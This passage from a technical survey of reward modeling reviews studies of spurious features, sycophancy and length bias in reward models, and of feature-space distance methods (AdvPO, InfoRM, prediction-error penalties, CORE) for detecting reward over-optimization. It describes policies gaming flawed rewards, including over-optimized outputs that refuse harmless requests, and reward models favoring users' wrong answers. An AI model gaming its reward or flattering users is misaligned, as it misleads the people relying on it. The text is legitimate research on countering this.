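| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The drops in accuracy shrank in every category, but partly because accuracy on the original text fell. On safety prompts, the penalty lowered accuracy on both the original and the altered text. The penalty still helped in practice. When each reward model picked the best of 64 responses, or selected training data in the same way, a language model judge preferred the robust model's results in up to 59% of cases.

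Later work has sought training methods that improve scores on the benchmark. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), for example, used it to compare three ways of training reward models built on Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5.

### Transfer between languages

Translation changes nearly every token but keeps most of the meaning, so it is a hard test of whether features depend on wording. *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) used a reward model for one language to align a language model in another, for summarization and open-ended dialogue. The results improved consistently and were sometimes better than with a reward model for the target language, according to both human and AI judges.

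In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) machine-translated 86,000 English comparisons into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, and trained 3-billion-parameter reward models on each version. On translated versions of RewardBench, the English-trained models beat those trained in the target language in all eight combinations of language and base model, by 2.6 to 6.0 points on average. In Korean, for example, a Llama model scored 71.6% after English training and 67.3% after Korean training. On Chinese chat, however, the English-trained models scored 11 to 14 points lower than the Chinese-trained ones.

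Errors in the machine translations may have handicapped the models trained in the target language, so the comparison probably overstates the advantage of training in English. Even a model that beats them can lose accuracy when it moves from English to another language. ArmoRM, an existing reward model, scored 90.4% on the English benchmark, 80.1% in Spanish and 69.6% in Chinese. A year later, Razin and colleagues measured losses of 9 to 11 points for French and Spanish, similar to ArmoRM's loss in Spanish.

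Hong and colleagues also measured how similarly the reward models represent translations of the same passage. For each passage, they collected the last hidden states in five languages and computed how much of the total the largest singular value accounts for. A share near 1 means that the five versions point in almost the same direction. The English-trained models stayed closest to the original language model and generalized best, even though training in other languages, especially Korean, pushed the versions closer together. Making translations more alike may also have erased distinctions that the reward model needed, but the measurement doesn't show this directly because it compared only versions of the same passage.

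### When two good qualities go together

Tests of wording keep the relevant qualities fixed, whereas Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, changed how those qualities vary together. The UltraFeedback dataset includes ratings of each response for truthfulness and for following instructions. They defined the true reward as ¼ of the truthfulness rating plus ¾ of the instruction-following rating, and used this reward to label pairs of responses. They then selected four training sets of 15,000 pairs in which the correlation between the differences in the two ratings ranged from 0 to 0.9. The reward model was a small network on top of frozen Llama 3 8B representations and did not have access to the ratings.

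Each model was tested on new pairs with the same correlation as its training set, and on pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, qualities in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Conflicting pairs are harder even at a correlation of zero. As the correlation rose to 0.9, accuracy on them fell by another 6.7 points, while accuracy on familiar pairs fell by only 1.7, so an ordinary held-out test would have missed most of the drop. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63, so training a reward model on it without any selection roughly matches the conditions in the third row.

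If the model had received the two ratings as inputs, 15,000 comparisons would have been plenty. By the earlier calculation for two correlated features, the standard error in the poorly covered direction would be about 0.05 at a correlation of 0.9. But the network also had to learn which directions in the representation correspond to truthfulness and which to following instructions, and the pairs that help separate them are mainly those in which the two ratings favor different responses. If the rating differences were Gaussian, such pairs would make up half of the training set at a correlation of 0 and 14% at 0.9.

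A second experiment tested new combinations of prompt and judging purpose. In Anthropic's preference data, people who judged helpfulness mostly saw ordinary requests, and people who judged harmlessness saw attempts to elicit harmful answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version with synthetic labels for the missing combinations, such as the helpfulness of answers to harmful requests. When the training data contained none of these combinations, three architectures scored 53.5% to 54.9% on them. When the data contained all combinations equally, they scored 60.0% to 63.7%. The best architecture, which penalized representations that revealed the judge's purpose, scored 3 points higher than the simplest when a tenth of the data came from these combinations, but no higher when none did.

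### Length, hedging and flattery

Surface features can correlate with quality in the same way. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a reward model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.34 with response length. Further training on pairs in which the preferred response was politer and happened to contain 37% more hedging words increased the correlation between the model's preferences and hedging from 0.07 to 0.26.

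RM-Bench measures the effect of style by pairing correct and incorrect responses of different lengths and formats. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a standard reward model ranked 87.6% of pairs correctly when the correct response had the more elaborate style, but only 42.0% when the incorrect one did. A debiasing method changed these figures to 74.0% and 54.3%, while correcting for length alone overcorrected, giving 46.3% and 72.0%. Averaged over all three levels of difficulty, accuracy was 66.5% before the debiasing method was applied and 65.7% after, so the method made the model's scores depend less on style without making the model better at recognizing correct content.

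If a surface feature corresponds to one direction in the hidden representation, we can remove it without retraining. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tried this on five reward models in *One Bias After Another* (2026). To find the direction for length, they took the average representation of verbose correct answers to math problems, subtracted the average for concise ones, and scaled the result to a unit vector p. They then replaced each representation h with h − (p·h)p before applying the linear layer. This sets the reward's weight along p to zero and leaves its weights in perpendicular directions unchanged.

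In an older model, the method reduced the correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07. Several newer models had the opposite bias and penalized correct answers for being long, presumably because their developers had curated the data against verbosity. The method also reduced a bias against expressions of uncertainty and, in three of the models, a bias towards answers in certain positions. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than a point, so these features occupy directions largely separate from those that represent quality.

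The reward models favored a wrong answer suggested by the user in 24% to 63% of cases, on questions they could otherwise answer. Removing a direction for agreement with the user, however, also made them less likely to favor correct suggestions. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement and useful signals share a direction in these models. They suggest that such biases are hard to remove because the corresponding features are correlated with quality in preference data, much as truthfulness and following instructions are in UltraFeedback.

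### Frozen and fine-tuned features

Wang and colleagues tested whether preference training creates the features that a reward needs or whether they are already in the pretrained language model. They fitted linear probes to frozen representations from Qwen3 models, using 18,800 responses that two stronger language models had scored for accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage of the question and fidelity to context. Each probe learned to predict one of these scores, with a sigmoid to keep the output in range, and the reward was the average of the five predictions. The table shows average results on four benchmarks.

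| Reward model | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Qwen3, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on pretrained features | 64.7% | 66.0% |
| Probes on features fine-tuned on 95,017 comparisons | 66.0% | 68.1% |
| Fine-tuned model with its own single score | 61.3% | 62.5% |

Fine-tuning the features added only 1 to 2 points, so the pretrained models already represented most of what the probes used. Probes on pretrained features beat the ordinary reward model, whose features were learned from ten times as many comparisons. But the probes learned from detailed scores by strong models, which carry more information than a choice between two responses. This result therefore doesn't show that frozen features are better, and the earlier RewardUQ results for general-purpose Qwen 3 models, where the only labels were comparisons, suggest the opposite.

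Wang and colleagues also edited 200 responses to make them worse in one quality at a time. In each case the score for that quality fell most, which suggests that the probes measure different things. But they were not fully separate, since making responses less clear lowered the clarity score by 0.93 and the compliance score by 0.86.

Other studies look for the features without choosing them in advance. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) rewrites the hidden representation as a combination of a few features from a much larger set, so that people can trace a score to features they can interpret. *SAFER* (2025) uses the same technique to find features related to safety. However, *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) found that, in a reward model trained on 400,000 comparisons, some responses had representations far from the typical ones for every preference dimension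 it had identified. It is unclear what the scores of these responses depend on.

A reward model can also be accurate even when its training data don't cover the feature space. Wang and colleagues' probes used 30,720 features for the smaller model and 49,152 for the larger, but were trained on only 18,800 responses, so thousands of directions never varied in the training data. Their benchmark results suggest that these directions matter little for ranking typical responses, but a policy optimized against the probes could still move along these directions.

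## Using distance in feature space to detect unreliable rewards

If coverage in feature space determines where neural reward models are reliable, the responses they score wrongly should be those whose features lie far from the training data. A developer could then find unreliable scores by measuring that distance, without collecting new human judgments, and lower them before an optimizer exploits them. Researchers have tried several distance measures, and the results depend heavily on which features they use.

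### Uncertainty from the last layer

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, turned the linear theory into a training method called AdvPO. The method starts from a finished reward model and uses its last-layer embedding e(x, y), the vector that the final linear layer turns into a score. From all the responses in the comparison data, it computes the matrix

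M = λI + sum of e eᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and the small constant λ makes M invertible. The uncertainty of a new response is

U(x, y) = b · √(e(x, y)ᵀM⁻¹e(x, y))

We invert M only once, so scoring a new response takes about d² multiplications. Apart from its scale, U resembles the coverage coefficient of an individual response. But M is built from the embeddings of single responses rather than the differences between compared responses, so, as with the covariance of raw features, a direction can appear covered even though comparisons can't determine its weight.

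For infinitely wide networks, the paper's theorem bounds the reward error by U plus a constant, but no such bound can hold for errors in these undetermined weights. Zhang and colleagues chose b² by trying 1, 5, 10 and 15, so U ranks responses by uncertainty but isn't a calibrated margin of error.

To test whether U tracks real errors, they used a 13-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward, much as Gao and colleagues did. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on its labels, with random errors in 30% of the pairs, and then optimized a policy without a KL penalty to provoke over-optimization. On both Anthropic's dialogues and summaries of Reddit posts, U rose as the gap between the learned and true rewards widened. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models tracked the gap less well, especially on the summaries. However, both U and the gap tend to grow during training,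 so a correlation between them doesn't necessarily show that U can identify the least accurately scored responses at any given step.

AdvPO then applies the pessimism of Zhu and colleagues. Let g be the difference between the policy's average embedding and that of a set of reference responses, here the preferred responses in the data. AdvPO maximizes

θ̂·g − b · √(gᵀM⁻¹g) − β · KL(π‖π₀)

where θ̂ is the vector of learned last-layer weights. The penalty applies to the policy's average embedding. The alternative is to subtract U from each response's score. Zhang and colleagues prove that this is more conservative, because the length of an average vector is never more than the average length. But as in the earlier example with a legal question and a casual chat, a penalty on the average can miss badly scored responses whose deviations cancel.

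The researchers also trained policies on real human preferences and compared their responses on 200 dialogues and 100 summaries. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and three people decided the pairs for which its judgments were inconsistent or tied.

| AdvPO compared with | Dialogues, wins | Dialogues, losses | Summaries, wins | Summaries, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0% | 20.0% | 75% | 18% |
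| PPO with the same reference responses | 35.5% | 25.0% | 55% | 39% |
| PPO with U subtracted from each score | 36.0% | 24.5% | 67% | 30% |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5% | 30.5% | 74% | 17% |

On the summaries, much of the advantage came from the reference responses. When PPO had them too, AdvPO's lead shrank to 16 points, with a standard error of about 10. The choice of checkpoints also favored AdvPO. The researchers kept the PPO checkpoint with the highest learned reward, which is a poor choice once over-optimization has begun. For AdvPO, they looked for a high reward without a continuous rise in uncertainty, so some of the gain may have come from stopping at a better time.

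### Outliers in a compressed representation

Last-layer embeddings can contain much information unrelated to quality, and a response can be unusual in that information without having a wrong score. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) try to remove such information before measuring distance. Their reward model, InfoRM, maps each response to a Gaussian distribution over vectors of 128 or 256 numbers, and a small network computes the reward from a vector drawn from that distribution. The training loss penalizes the KL divergence between this distribution and a standard Gaussian. Keeping information about a response raises the penalty, so training favors keeping only what helps predict preferences.

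The next step is to collect responses from the policy before reinforcement learning and compute the mean μ and covariance V of their compressed vectors. The Mahalanobis distance of a new response with vector s is

D = √((s − μ)ᵀV⁻¹(s − μ))

This distance measures each deviation relative to the usual variation in its direction. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 10 and another has 0.1. A response that differs from the mean by 5 in the first feature is half a standard deviation away, while one that differs by 1 in the second is ten standard deviations away. Euclidean distance would rank the first response as farther from the mean. Miao and colleagues tested Euclidean and cosine distance on one model and dataset. The Euclidean distances of over-optimized and normal responses overlapped heavily, and cosine distance was close to zero for nearly all responses.

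They tested the Mahalanobis distance on four language models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B) and 15 datasets. GPT-4 labeled a response as over-optimized if it was highly repetitive, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question. For every model and dataset, they report that the labeled responses were clear outliers, while the optimized policy's other responses stayed close to those of the original policy.

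This is unusually consistent, but the evidence is a set of plots, with no rates of missed cases or false alarms. GPT-4's criteria also cover only obvious failures, so they would not catch a fluent, relevant answer that cites an invented court case.

The distance can also be used during training to detect when the reward becomes unreliable. If the compressed vectors are Gaussian with 128 dimensions, a typical response from the original policy has a distance of about 11.3, and only 1% exceed 13.0. Miao and colleagues tracked the share of responses beyond the 1% threshold, which stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. For a standard reward model on Llama 2, stopping training when this share rose gave better policies than using a KL penalty.

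Alternatively, subtracting a multiple of D from the reward discourages outliers throughout training. This table compares policies trained with InfoRM and the distance penalty against policies trained with InfoRM and a KL penalty, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Language model | Helpfulness, wins | Helpfulness, losses | Harmlessness, wins | Harmlessness, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 57.0% | 13.0% | 30.0% | 24.2% |
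| Llama 3 8B | 62.4% | 16.8% | 32.0% | 26.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.7% | 15.9% | 33.3% | 27.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.2% | 17.0% | 31.6% | 27.5% |

The distance penalty did much better than the KL penalty on helpfulness, where InfoRM showed no visible over-optimization even without a penalty. It did only slightly better on harmlessness, where some over-optimization remained. The main benefit of the distance penalty may therefore be that it restricts the policy less where the reward is already reliable.

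Miao and colleagues argue that their penalty is equivalent to pessimism with a linear reward. If both responses in each comparison come independently from the original policy, Σ equals 2V, and D is √2 times the coverage coefficient. But their reward model computes the reward with a small neural network instead of a linear layer. The comparisons in their main experiments also came from Anthropic's datasets, while the original policies were models fine-tuned on ShareGPT conversations. So D measures how far a response is from the original policy's usual output, and only indirectly how far it is from the reward model's training data.

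The most important negative result is that many outliers in a standard reward model's features were normal responses, so being an outlier did not reliably indicate over-optimization. Miao and colleagues conclude that their penalty and alarm work only in InfoRM's compressed space. The result may still be compatible with AdvPO, which uses ordinary last-layer embeddings, because a policy's average uncertainty can rise along with its average error even if many individual outliers are harmless. The negative result also rests on a visual comparison of the two feature spaces, not a measured detection rate.

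### Prediction error as a distance

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) estimates unfamiliarity without a covariance matrix. It adapts random network distillation, a reinforcement learning technique in which one network learns to predict another's output on familiar inputs. The prediction error tends to be larger on unfamiliar inputs, so an agent that gets a bonus for this error explores new situations. The paper's method, called caution, instead subtracts the error from the reward.

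The network to be predicted consists of the first ten layers of a frozen reward model, whose output is a hidden state T(x, y). A lightweight predictor P learns to reproduce this hidden state on up to 5,000 responses that the language model wrote to training questions, with no labels for correctness. The adjusted score of a new response is

r̂(x, y) − λ · |P(x, y) − T(x, y)|²

after both parts have been scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. In the experiments, λ was the penalty's share of a weighted mix, so λ = 1 means selecting by the penalty alone.

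The language model was Llama 3.2 3B, and the main reward model was a small one from the OpenAssistant project. The predictor was trained only on responses to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Yu and colleagues then tested best-of-n sampling on new GSM8K problems, on the harder problems of MATH-500, and on BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks. The table gives accuracy at the number of responses that worked best and at 512, the largest number tested.

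| Dataset | Selection by | Best accuracy | Accuracy with 512 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Reward | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| GSM8K | Penalty | 81.3% | 80.3% |
| GSM8K | Both | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | Reward | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| MATH-500 | Penalty | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| MATH-500 | Both | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | Reward | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| BigBench-Hard | Penalty | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | Both | 18.5% | 11.0% |

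With 512 responses, the combined score was almost 10 points more accurate on GSM8K than the reward alone. The combined score's accuracy also fell slightly, from 82.6% to 81.1%, although Yu and colleagues describe its improvement as monotonic.

The choice of features also mattered here. When the predictor learned to match a randomly initialized network instead of the reward model, no penalty weight raised the best accuracy above that of the reward alone. With 512 responses, the highest accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the reward model's features at the same weight.

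More accurate predictors did not detect unreliable rewards better. Predictors with the reward model's full architecture had about half the error of simpler ones, but using them gave lower accuracy with 512 responses (78.4% to 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2%). Yu and colleagues explain that an accurate predictor can also reproduce the hidden states of unfamiliar responses. The method therefore needs a predictor that generalizes poorly, and how poorly it generalizes depends on design choices that have no counterpart in the coverage coefficient.

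### When the penalty alone beats the reward

Selecting by the penalty alone worked better than selecting by the reward on all three datasets. On MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, adding the reward to the penalty lowered accuracy. If the penalty only removed errors from an otherwise useful reward, we would expect the combination to do best, as it did on GSM8K. On the other two, the penalty worked as its own selection rule, picking the response most like those the language model usually writes.

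Formatting is part of the explanation. The GSM8K prompt asks for the final answer on a line in a fixed format, and Yu and colleagues note that many responses contain the right answer but don't follow this format. Typical responses follow it more often. In one of their examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution without the required line first among 1,000 responses, while the combined score ranked it 996th. In another, the combined score ranked first a short, correct solution that the reward model had ranked 976th.

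Formatting could also explain the 1.7% accuracy on BigBench-Hard. Many of its tasks are multiple choice, so random guesses in the right format should score higher. Presumably, most of the highest-reward responses contained no answer that the grader could parse.

These results show that the penalty helps on such tasks, but they are weaker evidence that feature distance identifies wrong rewards. A more direct test would keep only correctly formatted responses and check whether the reward model is less accurate on those with larger prediction errors.

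Selecting the most typical response works when the language model usually gets the answer right, but it tends to reject a rare correct solution to a hard problem. Finding such solutions is a main reason for drawing hundreds of responses.

The paper's theory assumes that responses are Gaussian and that the true and learned rewards are linear. It also assumes that the two rewards agree on every feature vector in a subspace covered by the data, and that the true reward depends only on directions inside this subspace. If the spurious part of the learned reward varies as much as the true reward does, plain best-of-n achieves 1/√2, or about 71%, of the best possible true reward. This fraction is the same for any number of responses, so the true reward keeps rising as the number grows, unlike in the experiments, where accuracy eventually fell.

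In the linear version of the theory, training never changes the predictor's weights outside the covered subspace, so the prediction error is roughly the length of the part of the feature vector outside that subspace. Subtracting enough of this error keeps the loss from growing with the number of responses. But a response that lies very far out along a covered direction gets no penalty. A real predictor may make errors there too, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

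### Penalties on the whole response distribution

Yu and colleagues contrast their method with an earlier one by Audrey Huang and colleagues, which limits how far the distribution of selected responses, π, moves from the language model's own distribution, π₀. The earlier method measures this distance with the χ² divergence, the average of (π/π₀ − 1)² under π₀. Yu and colleagues call it too conservative because it treats all unlikely responses alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them. They acknowledge that it has strong theoretical guarantees and prevents accuracy from falling as the number of responses grows.

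The χ² and Mahalanobis penalties follow from different assumptions about the reward. If the reward may be any function and the compared responses come from π₀, the coverage coefficient defined by Zhan and colleagues is √(χ²/2), so a χ² penalty is the natural form of pessimism. A Mahalanobis penalty is natural for a linear reward.

We can calculate both coefficients for best-of-N sampling. With N independent responses and no ties, the selected response has a χ² divergence of N²/(2N − 1) − 1. If the learned reward is linear and the features are Gaussian, the average feature vector shifts by the expected maximum of N standard normal draws.

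| Responses drawn | Coefficient, any reward | Coefficient, linear reward |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 64 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| 512 | 11.3 | 2.2 |

The coefficient for an arbitrary reward grows roughly as √N/2, while the coefficient for a linear reward grows only as √(log N). With N = 512 responses, assuming linearity reduces the coefficient by a factor of five. It also reduces the error that the coefficient multiplies, because there are fewer functions to choose from. If the reward is not linear, the resulting penalty may be too small. A KL penalty does little to limit best-of-n sampling, since choosing from 512 responses gives a divergence of only 5.2 nats.

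On GSM8K, Yu and colleagues found that the prediction-error penalty was more robust than χ² regularization and two other sampling methods as the number of responses grew. Combining it with any of them was about as stable as using it alone. The comparison covers only this dataset, where typical responses are usually correct.

Miao and colleagues call their penalty "distribution-level" because it doesn't constrain the probability of each token, but the name can be misleading because the penalty uses a separate distance for each response. Of the feature-based methods, only AdvPO penalizes a property of the policy as a whole.

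### Too far in a familiar direction

The most detailed study of where optimized outputs end up in a reward model's feature space is *CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026), which trained a video generator with 1.3 billion parameters against a fixed reward model. The reward model was trained on pairs of videos and scores a compressed, noisy version of each video, called a latent, without decoding it into images.

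| Training step | Reward | Amount of motion | Image quality | Mean score, real videos | Mean score, generated videos | Spread relative to real videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 0.551 | 0.666 | 1.16 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.2 | 67.1 | 0.554 | 0.753 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.8 | 64.2 | 0.540 | 0.781 | 0.74 |

The reward rose while motion and image quality fell, and the generated videos bunched together in the reward model's feature space. The spread in the last column is the typical distance between neighboring generated videos divided by the typical distance between neighboring real videos.

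The researchers then plotted the features that feed the final scoring network. Real videos lay along one direction, ordered from low scores to high. Generated videos lay beyond the high-scoring end and received uniformly high rewards. The data therefore cover this direction, but not as far along it as the generated videos went.

A detector would miss this problem if it measured only the part of a feature vector outside the covered subspace, as the prediction error does in the linear theory of Yu and colleagues. Mahalanobis distance and the uncertainty in AdvPO would detect it because both grow with distance in every direction. But a penalty whose size is set by linear theory could still be too small.

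In the earlier example of a slightly curved reward, the coverage coefficient of about 68 at t = 20 was a clear warning. But with 10,000 scores, the margin of error was only 0.13, while the prediction was 19 too high. AdvPO, InfoRM and the prediction-error method all tune the strength of the penalty by experiment. Tuning can correct the size of the penalty, but the linear guarantee then no longer applies.

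The videos got worse as they moved beyond the data, so quality was not linear in these features over that range. Even when the data cover a direction, scores far along it cannot be trusted unless the data extend far enough to show where the reward stops being linear.

Distance along one direction may not explain the whole failure. Generated and real videos were almost perfectly separable, and only 1.3% of a video's nearest neighbors came from the other group, so the two groups may also have differed in directions that the training data did not cover. The scoring network is also nonlinear. The reward model uses some of the generator's layers, so the features may have changed during training. The evidence for language models is indirect because, as Su and colleagues point out, small continuous changes to a latent can move the reward, and such changes are not possible with discrete tokens.

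CoRe addresses unreliable rewards by updating the reward model's training data as the generator changes. Before each generator update, it trains the final scoring layers for ten steps on newly generated videos and on real videos of high and low quality. The generated videos need no human labels because the loss treats a preferred real video as better than both a generated video for the same prompt and a low-quality real one. Two further terms keep the generator and its features close to real videos. With all these parts, the total score on VBench, a standard benchmark for generated video, rose from 83.96 to 84.92.

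Refitting the reward model was not enough on its own. Some runs refitted it but used a fixed target score and did not keep the features close to those of real videos. In these runs, the amount of motion first rose to between 84 and 90, then fell below 20 as the generator learned to produce nearly still videos.
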